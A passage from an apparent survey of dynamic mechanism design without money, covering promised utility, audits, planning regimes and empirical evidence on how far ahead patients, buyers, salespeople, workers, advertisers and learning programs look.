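For two agents with smoothly distributed values, Balseiro and colleagues prove that the share of welfare lost shrinks in proportion to 1−γ, and that no mechanism can do better. Their guarantee for n > 2 agents is much weaker, of order (1−γ)^(1/(n+4)). With three agents and γ = 0.99, this expression is 0.52, compared with 0.01 for 1−γ. Blanchard and Jaillet (2024), in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, later achieved the rate 1−γ for any number of agents. They also showed that the loss need never exceed order √(1−γ), whatever the distribution of values, and is often smaller.

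| Agents' values | Loss per round, discounted agents | Loss per round, game of T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A few fixed levels, ties rare | √(1−γ) | 1/√T |
| Smoothly distributed | 1−γ | 1/T |
| Exact ties common | At most (1−γ)e^(−c/√(1−γ)) | 1/T |

The table leaves out constant factors and logarithms, and c is a positive constant.

A rough calculation explains the middle column. Over an effective horizon of N = 1/(1−γ) rounds, random reports leave debts of about √N, so the planner has to settle about 1/√N per round. With smooth values, it can do this in rounds where the agents' values are nearly equal, and the waste grows with the square of the amount settled per round, which gives 1/N. If values take a few levels that never coincide, settling a debt always gives the resource to someone who values it distinctly less, so the waste is proportional to the amount, which gives 1/√N. If exact ties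 are common, the planner can settle its debts by breaking ties, which wastes nothing. In the two-value example, the agents tie in half of all rounds.

A simpler method is to ration reports. In a mechanism that Jackson and Sonnenschein proposed in 2007, each agent may report each value only as often as it is expected to occur. In the two-value example, each agent could claim 1 fifty times in 100 rounds, so an agent whose value is 1 in 55 rounds has to lie in five of them. In general, a cycle of τ rounds forces about √τ lies. Balseiro and colleagues extended this mechanism to discounted agents and found that the cycles must be much shorter than the effective horizon. Otherwise a rival could use up its high reports early in the cycle, when they hurt the other agent most. Shorter cycles force lies in a larger share of rounds, so the loss is at least of order √(1−γ). The advantage of rationing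 is that all its equilibria are nearly efficient when agents are patient, whereas promised utility has a truth-telling equilibrium but may also have worse ones.

Both papers assume that the planner discounts at the same rate as the agents. Blanchard and Jaillet call their agents "myopic" only in the sense that the agents don't know their own future values.

### Promises that fall due after the window

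A fixed-window agent ignores any promise the planner would keep only in a later window. In the last round of its window, it claims the highest possible value, so the planner can learn nothing useful from the claim. Promises still work in earlier rounds if the planner keeps them before the window ends. If all agents share windows of N rounds, each window is in effect a separate N-round game, and the right-hand column of the table applies with T = N.

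With two agents and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the last round yields 1/2 instead of the ideal 2/3. In 20-round windows, this round alone lowers the average yield per round by 0.0083, or 1.25% of the ideal. The planner cannot avoid this kind of loss by breaking ties, so common ties make the loss exponentially small for discounted agents but not in a finite game.

In a second-price auction, freezing the rules within a window keeps fixed-window agents truthful. Without money, a frozen rule would remove every reward and punishment inside the window, so the agents would exaggerate in every round. The planner therefore has to respond to reports quickly and deliver the rewards and punishments they earn before the window closes. In the two-round example, a window boundary between the rounds reduces the total from 1.4 to 1.2.

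A moving-window agent has no such last round. In that example, an agent who looks one round ahead would be honest in the first round. But promises due beyond the agent's window have no effect, so the planner has to repay this agent promptly too.

### Trading influence in repeated votes

Groups that make joint decisions face a similar problem. In *From Equals to Despots*, Carrasco and Fuchs study a group that chooses a number between 0 and 1 in every round, as countries in a common market might when setting a joint tariff. Each member has a favourite number that only they know and that changes at random from round to round. The ideal decision is an average of the favourites with constant weights.

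Under a simple average, members exaggerate. Suppose there are two members. One favours 0.6, and the other will report 0.5 on average. The first member can move the expected decision to 0.6 by reporting 0.7. If members don't care about later rounds, the only remedy is to make the decision less sensitive to reports, which pulls it towards the centre even when a member has good reason to want an extreme outcome.

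Members who care about the future can trade current influence for future influence. Under the best contract, a member who makes an extreme report gets more weight in the current decision and less influence later. A member with a mild preference would rather save their influence, so extreme reports become credible. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the group can get arbitrarily close to the ideal but never reach it. Reaching it would require later decisions to ignore today's reports, and members would then exaggerate again.

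Carrasco and Fuchs compare this with a scheme by Alessandra Casella in which members receive one vote per round and can store it for issues they care about more. Carrasco and Fuchs's contract also lets members borrow votes from the future. All members start as equals, but in groups of two or more, all but one eventually run out of influence, and the remaining member decides everything from then on. A country with no say left would presumably want to leave the common market, so the contract suits only groups whose members cannot leave.

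### Making every equilibrium a good one

Honesty is an equilibrium under promised utility, but agents might settle on a different one. In *Repeated Nash Implementation*, Mezzetti and Renou (2015) ask when a designer can make every equilibrium produce the intended outcome. In their setting, all the agents know the current state of the world, but the designer does not.

In their first example, a seller offers a good in each of two rounds. Its quality is 10 or 14 with equal probability, and both sides can see which. The designer wants the buyer to pay what the good is worth, but no mechanism can guarantee this in one round. If some behavior leads to a price of 10 when the quality is 10, the two sides can behave the same way when it is 14. The buyer is then better off, and the seller is equally well off because the seller's payoff depends only on the price.

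With two rounds, the designer can let the seller object in round 1 and receive a guaranteed price of 11 in round 2. A seller who expects honest reports in round 2 expects 12 on average and does not object. A seller who expects both sides to report 10 regardless of quality prefers the guaranteed 11 and objects, so always reporting 10 in round 2 cannot be part of an equilibrium. The full mechanism allows further objections, which rule out lies in round 1. A seller who considers only the current round would have no reason to object, because the reward comes in round 2.

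Mezzetti and Renou call the general condition dynamic monotonicity. For every joint lie that leads to a wrong outcome, there must be an offer that some agent would accept if the agents were telling that lie and refuse if everyone were honest. They prove that the condition is necessary, and close to sufficient, for any horizon and any discount factor.

Their second example shows what patience changes. Two experts know which of two tasks is useful, and their employer does not. If both name the same task, they do it together for a wage of 1 each. The useful task then costs each of them 1 in effort, and the useless one costs nothing. If they name different tasks, each does the one the other named, for a wage of 2, and doing the useful task alone costs 3. An expert's payoffs in one round are:

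| Own report | Other expert truthful | Other expert lies |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0 | 2 |
| Lie | −1 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the experts cooperate by deceiving their employer. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, their collusion unravels if they know which round is the last or share a fixed window. If the rounds never end, experts with γ of at least 1/2 can keep lying together under this rule.

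The employer can do better by letting an expert object and work alone on the task both have named, with a suitable wage and later terms. Working alone costs 3 if the task is useful and nothing if it is useless, so the offer is worth 3 more to an expert who is lying with its colleague than to an honest one. Continued collusion is worth 1 per round, or T_γ in total. If T_γ is below 3, which means γ is below 2/3, the employer can set terms that only a colluding expert would accept. If γ is 2/3 or higher, no mechanism rules out the collusion. With very patient agents and no last round, a designer can guarantee only outcomes that the agents could not all improve on by lying together.

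### Audits backed by the threat of exclusion

Promised utility requires the planner to know how each agent's values are distributed. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) replaces this knowledge with audits. After giving out the resource, the planner can pay to learn the winner's true value. It cannot take the resource back, but it can exclude a winner who lied from all later rounds.

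Suppose the planner audits each winner with probability p. A lie gains an agent at most 1, so the agent is honest whenever p times its expected future payoff is at least 1. With p = 0.1, an agent who expects 0.1 per round is honest until about 100 rounds remain. For K agents, the total welfare loss is at most K(K−1)/p, and the planner makes pT audits on average.

The planner can save audits by starting with a low probability and raising it as the remaining rounds run out. With t rounds played, Dai and colleagues audit the winner with probability

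4(1 + K²) / ((T − t) × q × c), or 1 if that is smaller,

where q is the planner's estimate of how often the agent wins and c is a value that at least one agent always reaches. Because agents might distort the estimates, the planner lets all of them flag an estimate as biased. In at least one equilibrium, the total loss is at most K² however long the game is, and the number of audits grows only like K³ log T.

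Suppose five agents each win a fifth of the time and c = 0.5. Once the planner has its estimates, the formula requires about 3,400 audits in 10,000 rounds and about 8,200 in a million. A fixed audit probability would have to be 0.8 to guarantee the same maximum loss of 25, which means 8,000 audits in 10,000 rounds and 800,000 in a million.

These results assume full-horizon agents, who add up their payoffs to round T without discounting. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet make the opposite assumption in the budget model of earlier sections. An agent who expects 0.1 per round and has 10,000 rounds left would lose 1,000 if excluded, so an audit probability of 0.1% is enough to deter it. If the agent discounts with γ = 0.99, it would lose at most 9.9, and the same argument requires an audit probability of about 10% in every round. The number of audits then grows in proportion to T instead of log T.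 At γ = 0.9, the agent would lose only 0.9, so the argument can't rule out lying even if the planner audits everyone. The same problem arises with fixed-window agents at the end of every window.

### Plans, commitments and limited foresight

Active systems theory, the Russian tradition that supplied the weight formula for the five agents, studies foresight separately from private information. In the models Novikov surveys, the designer knows the agent's costs, sets a plan for each round and pays the agent for carrying it out. The remaining difficulty is that the participants look only part of the way ahead.

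Under the best payment rule, the designer covers the agent's cost in a round only if the agent has followed the plan in every round so far, so one deviation ends all later payments. If costs are never negative, following the plan leaves the agent with zero in each round, and deviating can't leave it with more. Even an agent that considers only the current round has no reason to deviate, and a tiny bonus is enough to make it prefer the plan.

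Paying for each round separately is weaker, because a crew might give up a small profit by skipping a hard job in round 1 so that it is fresher and has lower costs in round 2. With separate payments, the designer can carry out only plans in which a crew would lose at least as much by deviating as it would later save.

The designer's own foresight matters as well. Novikov distinguishes four planning regimes:

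| Regime | How the designer plans |
|---|---|
| DAS1, current | One round at a time |
| DAS2, rolling without commitment | Several rounds ahead, free to revise the plan each round |
| DAS3, rolling with commitment | Several rounds ahead, bound by the plans already announced |
| DAS4, programme | All rounds at once, before the first |

The programme regime does at least as well as the better of the two rolling regimes, which does at least as well as planning one round at a time. No other ranking holds in general.

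One condition determines when a designer can make promises without losing anything by them. Let J be the number of past rounds that affect the current payoff, L0 the number of rounds for which the designer commits itself, and ξ0 the number of future rounds it takes into account. If payments depend on history and

J + (L0 − 1) ≤ ξ0,

then the two rolling regimes do equally well. The last committed round lies L0 − 1 rounds ahead, and its effects last for J more, so the condition says that the designer can foresee everything its commitment will affect. If payoffs depend on the last two rounds and the designer looks five rounds ahead, it can safely commit for up to four rounds.

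More foresight can also make things worse. Suppose a deviation lowers a participant's payoff by 1 now, raises it by 2 in the next round and lowers it by 3 in the round after that. A participant who considers only the current round sees a loss and complies. One who looks one round ahead sees a net gain of 1 and deviates. One who looks two rounds ahead sees a net loss of 2 and complies. Novikov reports a similar example in which planning one round at a time does better than the rolling regime without commitment. A designer who relies on later punishment should therefore make sure that participants who can foresee the gain can also foresee the punishment.

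An agent who looks further ahead than the designer may deviate early to change the designer's later plans. This resembles the ratchet effect, but the agent has no private information to hide, and the designer fails to foresee the manipulation. In Novikov's example, both sides are better off, presumably because the agent's foresight makes up for what the designer misses. The agent has no reason to deviate early under history-dependent payments, or when the plans already satisfy the condition for separate payments.

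### How hard the best mechanism is to compute

History-dependent rewards and punishments are hard to optimise because there are so many possible histories. With three possible states of the world and two actions, 20 rounds can unfold in 6^20 ways, or more than 10^15. For a designer who faces one agent, Zhang and Conitzer give a linear program that finds the best mechanism in polynomial time for any fixed number of rounds, but the program's size grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If the horizon can be arbitrarily long, guaranteeing even slightly more than 7/8 of the best achievable payoff is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

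For a one-round agent, computing time grows only linearly with the number of rounds. Promises do not influence this agent, so the designer does not need to record them. The best mechanism depends only on the date, the current state, and the previous state and action, which determine the probability of each current state.

Zhang and Conitzer prove that, with a patient agent, mechanisms that ignore history and use only the date and the current state can do arbitrarily worse than the best mechanism. Finding a good mechanism of this restricted kind is also just as hard as finding one that uses history. Using history can still be worthwhile. In their experiments, one-round agents were easier to exploit and patient agents were easier to cooperate with, and cooperation could benefit the designer more in the long run even when the designer's and agent's preferences tended to conflict.

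Promised utility reduces each agent's past to a single number, so the planner doesn't have to track a rapidly growing set of histories. This works because the agents' values are independent from one round to the next, so a lie today doesn't change what an agent expects to want tomorrow. If values persist, an agent who has lied and one who told the truth expect different things from the same promise. Balseiro and colleagues note that the planner would then also have to track "threat utility", which could make the problem far larger.

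## Evidence on how far ahead people, firms and learning programs look

A designer can't observe how much weight an agent puts on future rounds, but can often see when the agent misreports. The timing is evidence about those weights because the models of foresight predict different patterns of misreporting between one rule change and the next.

### A test based on timing

Suppose a buyer values every unit at more than 0.6, pays 0.6 per round in windows of ten rounds, and can trigger a price cut of 0.3 by refusing once. A frozen rule applies the cut to the ten rounds of the next window, while a reacting rule applies it to the ten rounds right after the refusal, even if some fall in the next window. The table shows the most that a buyer in a long game would give up in rounds 1, 5 and 10 to trigger the cut.

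| Buyer | Frozen, round 1 | Frozen, round 5 | Frozen, round 10 | Reacting, round 1 | Reacting, round 5 | Reacting, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Fixed-window | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Moving-window, three later rounds | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Full-horizon | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

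Under the frozen rule, a discounted buyer's temptation grows by a factor of 1/γ each round, so the buyer misreports mostly near the end of the window. Under the reacting rule, the fixed-window buyer misreports early, stops near the end of the window and starts again in round 11. The discounted buyer is equally tempted in every round under that rule.

A designer needs both rules to tell all five buyers apart. One-round and fixed-window buyers both report truthfully under the frozen rule, and the other three differ only in how strongly they are tempted to misreport under the reacting rule. The designer also needs a comparison group, because demand may vary with the calendar for unrelated reasons.

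The best field evidence comes from price schedules that sellers or insurers announce in advance, not from mechanisms that learn. These schedules still reveal foresight, because a customer's purchases today change the price that customer pays later.

### Health insurance with a yearly deductible

Many American health plans have a deductible, an amount the patient must spend each year before the insurer starts to pay. The count usually resets every January. A patient who expects to pass the deductible has less reason to avoid a doctor's visit in spring, because paying for the visit brings them closer to cheaper care.

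Aron-Dine, Einav and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, tested whether patients take this into account. They compared employees who joined the same plan in different months. All paid full price at first, but late joiners had less time to pass the deductible before January. An extra dollar of care at the end of the year would cost those who joined between February and April just over 50 cents on average, and those who joined between August and October about 80 cents, a difference that a one-round patient would ignore.

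The sample covered 102,022 employees at three firms. To allow for seasonal illness and hiring, Aron-Dine and colleagues used employees in plans without a deductible as a comparison group. When the expected end-of-year price was 10 cents higher, the chance of any claim in the first three months fell by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of about 58%, and early spending fell by 7.8%. They found no such effect on spending in the same months of the following year, when everyone had a full year of cover.

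About 138,000 people who joined drug plans in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, when they turned 65 showed a similar response. Later joiners faced a higher end-of-year price in plans with a deductible and a lower one in plans without, which makes a purely seasonal explanation less likely.

These results show that not all patients are one-round patients. They don't separate patients who discount the future from patients with a one-year window, since both respond to the end-of-year price. They also don't imply full foresight, since Aron-Dine and colleagues calculated in an earlier version of the paper that the response may be substantially smaller than fully forward-looking patients would show.

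### A gap in drug cover

Dalton, Gowrisankaran and Town (2015), in *Salience, Myopia, and Complex Dynamic Incentives*, used a different feature of Medicare's drug plans, the coverage gap. In 2008, patients on the standard plan paid about 25% of their drug costs until total spending reached $2,510. In this gap, they then paid the full price until it reached about $5,900.

A patient who is certain to end the year in the gap pays $25 at once for a $100 drug bought before the gap. The purchase also uses up $75 of insurance that would otherwise have paid for a later drug, so its true cost is $100. A patient who gives equal weight to costs throughout the year therefore has no reason to buy less on entering the gap.

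A patient who discounts the future gives the later $75 less weight when the gap is further away. With a weekly discount factor of 0.96, the drug seems to cost $58 when the gap is 20 weeks away and $94 when it is two weeks away, so spending should fall gradually as the gap approaches. A patient who considers only the current round sees a price of $25 until the gap and $100 inside it, so spending should stay level and then drop suddenly.

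Dalton and colleagues followed 1,743 patients whose spending had reached at least $2,000, but not yet the gap, between the end of March and late July. At least 94% of them later entered the gap. Their weekly spending was flat until the total reached about $2,380, where a single expensive prescription could take a patient into the gap. It then dropped, and was 28% lower inside the gap. In a plan whose gap began at $4,000, spending did not drop at $2,510, so the timing of an illness or a season is unlikely to explain the drop.

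The flat stretch is evidence against ordinary discounting. Dalton and colleagues also fitted a model of present bias, but it could not produce a drop as sharp as the one observed, even when they gave future costs no weight. The best fit came from a model in which patients ignore the gap's prices until they enter it. A moving-window patient who looks only a week or two ahead would behave almost the same way.

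Other researchers have summarised similar behaviour with a single discount factor. Dalton and colleagues cite an estimate by Einav and co-authors of 0.96 per week, which gives an effective horizon of 25 weeks and a factor of 0.12 per year. Such an estimate can describe average behaviour fairly well but still predict the wrong timing. *Prescription Drug Use under Medicare Part D*, which uses claims from 2006 to 2009, also finds substantial myopia, and finds that prominent plan features have an effect beyond changing the patient's costs.

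The two main studies are compatible if foresight depends on what people notice. New members of a plan with a deductible see it on their first bill, whereas a coverage gap may not appear on a bill for months. But the studies also cover different people, and neither tests this explanation directly.

### Travellers who wait and salespeople who bunch deals

In *Are Consumers Strategic?*, Li, Granados and Netessine (2014) combined posted fares with booking data to estimate the share of air travellers who delay a purchase because they expect fares to fall. The estimated share ranged from 5.2% to 19.2% across the middle half of markets, and was higher for short trips with attractive alternatives.

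The remaining travellers are not necessarily one-round agents. Even a patient traveller has good reason to buy at once if they expect fares to rise or would lose a lot by missing the flight. Li and co-authors therefore had to assume how travellers predict fares, and they tried several assumptions, including perfect foresight. They found that strategic travellers do not always reduce an airline's revenue. A promise never to lower fares was more likely to raise revenue in business markets than in leisure markets, where it could even reduce revenue.

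Students may look further ahead. Aron-Dine and colleagues cite Chevalier and Goolsbee, who found that demand for college textbooks depends on how soon a new edition is due.

Salespeople on quarterly commission can influence their own later terms more than travellers can. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019) describes a typical software commission that rises from 2% on sales of $100,000 to 25% on sales of $8 million. Rising rates reward salespeople for closing several deals in the same quarter. Suppose a salesperson earns 5% on the first $500,000 in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. Two $500,000 deals in separate quarters earn the salesperson $50,000. If the salesperson cuts the price of one by $100,000 to close both in the same quarter, the commission rises to $65,000 and the firm loses $100,000 in revenue.

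Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a large software vendor agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal was better for their commission, which cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, reports that the data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, Larkin compared the commission with what the salesperson would have earned by closing it one quarter earlier or later.

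A quarterly sales cycle is not evidence of fixed-window agents, because the pay scheme would give a full-horizon salesperson the same reason to bunch deals. A fixed-window salesperson might rush a deal to close it this quarter, but would never hold one back for a better commission in the next. Kwak reports that discounts were highest at the start and end of the quarter. The discounts at the start may include compensation for customers who agreed to wait, and arranging such a delay would require the salesperson to look past the end of the previous quarter.

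The salespeople may not be the only cause of the pattern. A reader with 25 years in the industry replied to Kwak that discounts above 30% usually need a manager's approval, that executives push for quarterly results, and that customers have learned to wait for the end of the quarter. If so, the price of a deal depends on how far ahead salespeople, management and customers each look, and sales records alone don't show how much each contributes.

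### Workers whose targets depend on their speed

The ratchet effect, in which good results bring harder targets, more closely resembles a mechanism that learns. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment that found substantial ratchet effects when firms and workers faced no competition. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. Participants looked far enough ahead to hold back output when there was no competition, so honest behaviour in a competitive market doesn't show that people lack foresight.

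*Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports two randomised experiments in a large warehouse. Workers earned a bonus that depended on their speed relative to a target rate. In the treatment group, working faster raised later targets and so lowered later bonuses.

In the first experiment, with 1,294 new workers, this incentive reduced effort by only 0.1%, a statistically insignificant amount. A model of fully rational workers predicted a fall of at least 5.5%, even after allowing for discounting, intrinsic motivation and fear of dismissal. The workers did care about money, since their effort had risen by 12.5% when the firm first added bonuses with fixed targets to hourly pay. In the second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, effort fell by 1.0%.

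Abeler and colleagues found that most of these workers, who look like one-round agents, had not grasped the incentive. They gave workers from the same warehouse an online task under either the original kind of scheme or a simpler one. The simpler scheme made the financial consequences explicit, removed random variation in its terms, and stopped today's effort from changing the reward for each unit of tomorrow's effort. Workers barely reacted to the future consequences under the original scheme, but came very close to the rational optimum under the simpler one.

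When Abeler and colleagues asked workers for the best strategy, 19% mentioned the future consequences under the original scheme and 44% under the simpler one. Workers who recognised the incentive online had also responded more strongly in the warehouse. After ten months of experience, most workers had still not learned the rule, although they could follow a simpler one almost at once. Abeler and colleagues add in the published version that even slight opacity can change behaviour a lot.

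### Different causes of the same behaviour

A discount factor estimated from behaviour can combine impatience, expected exit, inattention and ignorance of the rule. Aron-Dine and colleagues add lack of cash, since a patient who expects to pass the deductible may still not have $150 for a visit today. A designer who sees only that people ignore the future can't tell why, but some studies narrow the possibilities.

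Expected exit cannot explain a weekly discount factor of 0.96 in Medicare's drug plans. Patients would have to leave at a rate of 4% a week, or 88% within a year, but enrolled patients can normally change plans only once a year. Exit is a more plausible explanation among employees. In the study by Aron-Dine and colleagues, only 63% of new plan members stayed with the firm through the following year. Among those who stayed, a 10-cent rise in the future price lowered early spending by 9.6%, compared with 7.8% in the full sample. People who expect to stay should respond more, but this difference is well within the margin of error.

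Lack of cash is a less likely explanation in Dalton and colleagues' study, because they believe the employer-plan members they studied had higher incomes than typical Medicare patients. Their model still can't show whether a patient forgot about the coverage gap or never knew about it. Abeler and colleagues likewise don't separate workers who never thought of the future consequences from those who decided working them out was not worth the effort.

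An experiment could separate the causes by changing one at a time. A reminder just before each decision should help people who know the rule but forget it, while people who never understood it need an explanation. Guaranteeing people a longer stay should affect only those who expected to leave. If none of these steps affects behaviour and people have enough cash, impatience is the most likely explanation.

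In a simulation by Dalton and colleagues, patients who fully took the coverage gap into account spent 31% less of their own money on drugs. A leaflet explaining the gap might produce part of that change if patients don't know about it, but it would do nothing for patients who understand the gap and don't care about next month.

### Bids in search advertising

Advertisers who bid for places beside search results can change their bids many times a day. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) covers all bids in 1,000 leading Overture keyword markets between June 2002 and June 2003. Advertisers there generally paid what they bid for each click.

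In their example, a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another. The two outbid each other by a cent at a time until the higher-value advertiser bids $0.61. The other can no longer win the top place at a profit, so it lowers its bid to the minimum of $0.05 and keeps the second place. The higher-value advertiser then lowers its bid to $0.06, and the two start outbidding each other again. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern for most keywords and most of the year.

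Each step is what an advertiser would do if it considered only the rival's current bid. With a single place for sale, the average price over the cycle is about $0.33. The advertisers could instead take turns at the minimum price and pay far less for the same share of time in that place. Most evidently did not manage this, perhaps because they looked only minutes ahead or because they couldn't coordinate. But the cycle does not prove that they looked only a short way ahead, since Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that similar price cycles can be an equilibrium between patient firms.

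Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated that an auction in which truthful bidding is optimal would have raised revenue from popular keywords by at least 7%, but would have earned about a third less on average across all keywords. They used each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its value, so both figures are lower bounds.

Cycling probably continued after Google and Yahoo! moved to auctions closer to second-price ones. In 2005, after this change, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the rankings for ten keywords about every seven minutes. The top advertisement typically changed after 14 minutes. Some markets were far more stable, and one advertiser kept the top place for "car rent" on Yahoo! for nearly 12 days.

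Software placed many of the Overture bids. An advertiser entered the most it would pay, and the program raised the bid by a cent whenever that won a better position. The program did not forecast how rivals would respond. Its bids therefore reveal little about how far ahead the advertiser was looking, because a firm that plans years ahead can use a program that behaves like a one-round agent.

### Learning programs

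Many newer programs learn their behaviour by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The developer usually sets a discount factor for training, and the program adjusts its actions to earn a higher discounted total. The behaviour it learns may reflect a shorter or longer horizon than the discount factor implies.

A program trained with γ = 0.99 may still act like a one-round agent if it never learns the delayed effect. Suppose a seller cuts the price only after five refusals in a row, and a program in training refuses a good offer at random 10% of the time. The program has a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing any given five offers in a row. If it rarely or never encounters the price cut, it has little reason to refuse. A program may also lack the memory to connect the current price with a much earlier refusal.

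The opposite error is also possible, because a program that maximises only its current payoff can behave as if it were planning ahead. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from financial markets. One program, the maker, sets how strongly each trade moves the price, and the other, the taker, chooses how much to buy or sell. Both hold cash and shares, and each measures its wealth at the current market price.

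Suppose the taker buys with probability φ, and that a purchase raises the price by a fraction x while a sale lowers it by a fraction y. The two possible objectives then depend on the following quantities:

- expected price growth in one round: φx − (1−φ)y
- long-run growth caused by trading: φ ln(1+x) + (1−φ) ln(1−y)

Programs that consider only the next round have an incentive to raise the first quantity, because both own shares and gain when the price rises, while programs that maximise long-run wealth have an incentive to raise the second. Both quantities increase when purchases move the price more and sales move it less. If purchases and sales are equally likely, x is 10% and y is 4%, the first quantity is 3% and the second is about 2.7%. Reducing y to zero raises them to 5% and about 4.8%.

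Foscari and colleagues prove that programs following a standard learning rule, without communicating, reach a region where the price keeps drifting above the level that outside news alone would produce. The result holds for both objectives under the conditions of the proof. An observer could not infer from the overpricing that the programs were patient or had learned to reward and punish each other. The effect depends on a positive total supply of shares. In a prediction market, every bet has someone on the other side, so the programs have no shared interest in higher prices. Foscari and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and don't expect real prices to rise without limit.

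The two objectives can still rank policies differently. If x and y are both 10% and purchases and sales are equally likely, the expected price change in the next round is zero, but long-run growth is about −0.5% per round, because a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves the price 1% lower. A one-round program would be indifferent between this policy and one that never moves the price, but a long-run program would prefer the constant price. To identify a program's horizon, a researcher has to find cases like this, where the best action depends on the objective.

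Researchers can vary foresight directly in simulations, as Islah and Light did by changing the number of periods their agents forecast. The timing test is also easier to apply to a learning program than to a person. Researchers can train copies of the same program under frozen and reacting rules, change the delay before a price cut, and record when each copy starts to refuse. Each copy must experience the price cut often enough during training, or the test will measure what the program has failed to discover instead of how far ahead it looks.
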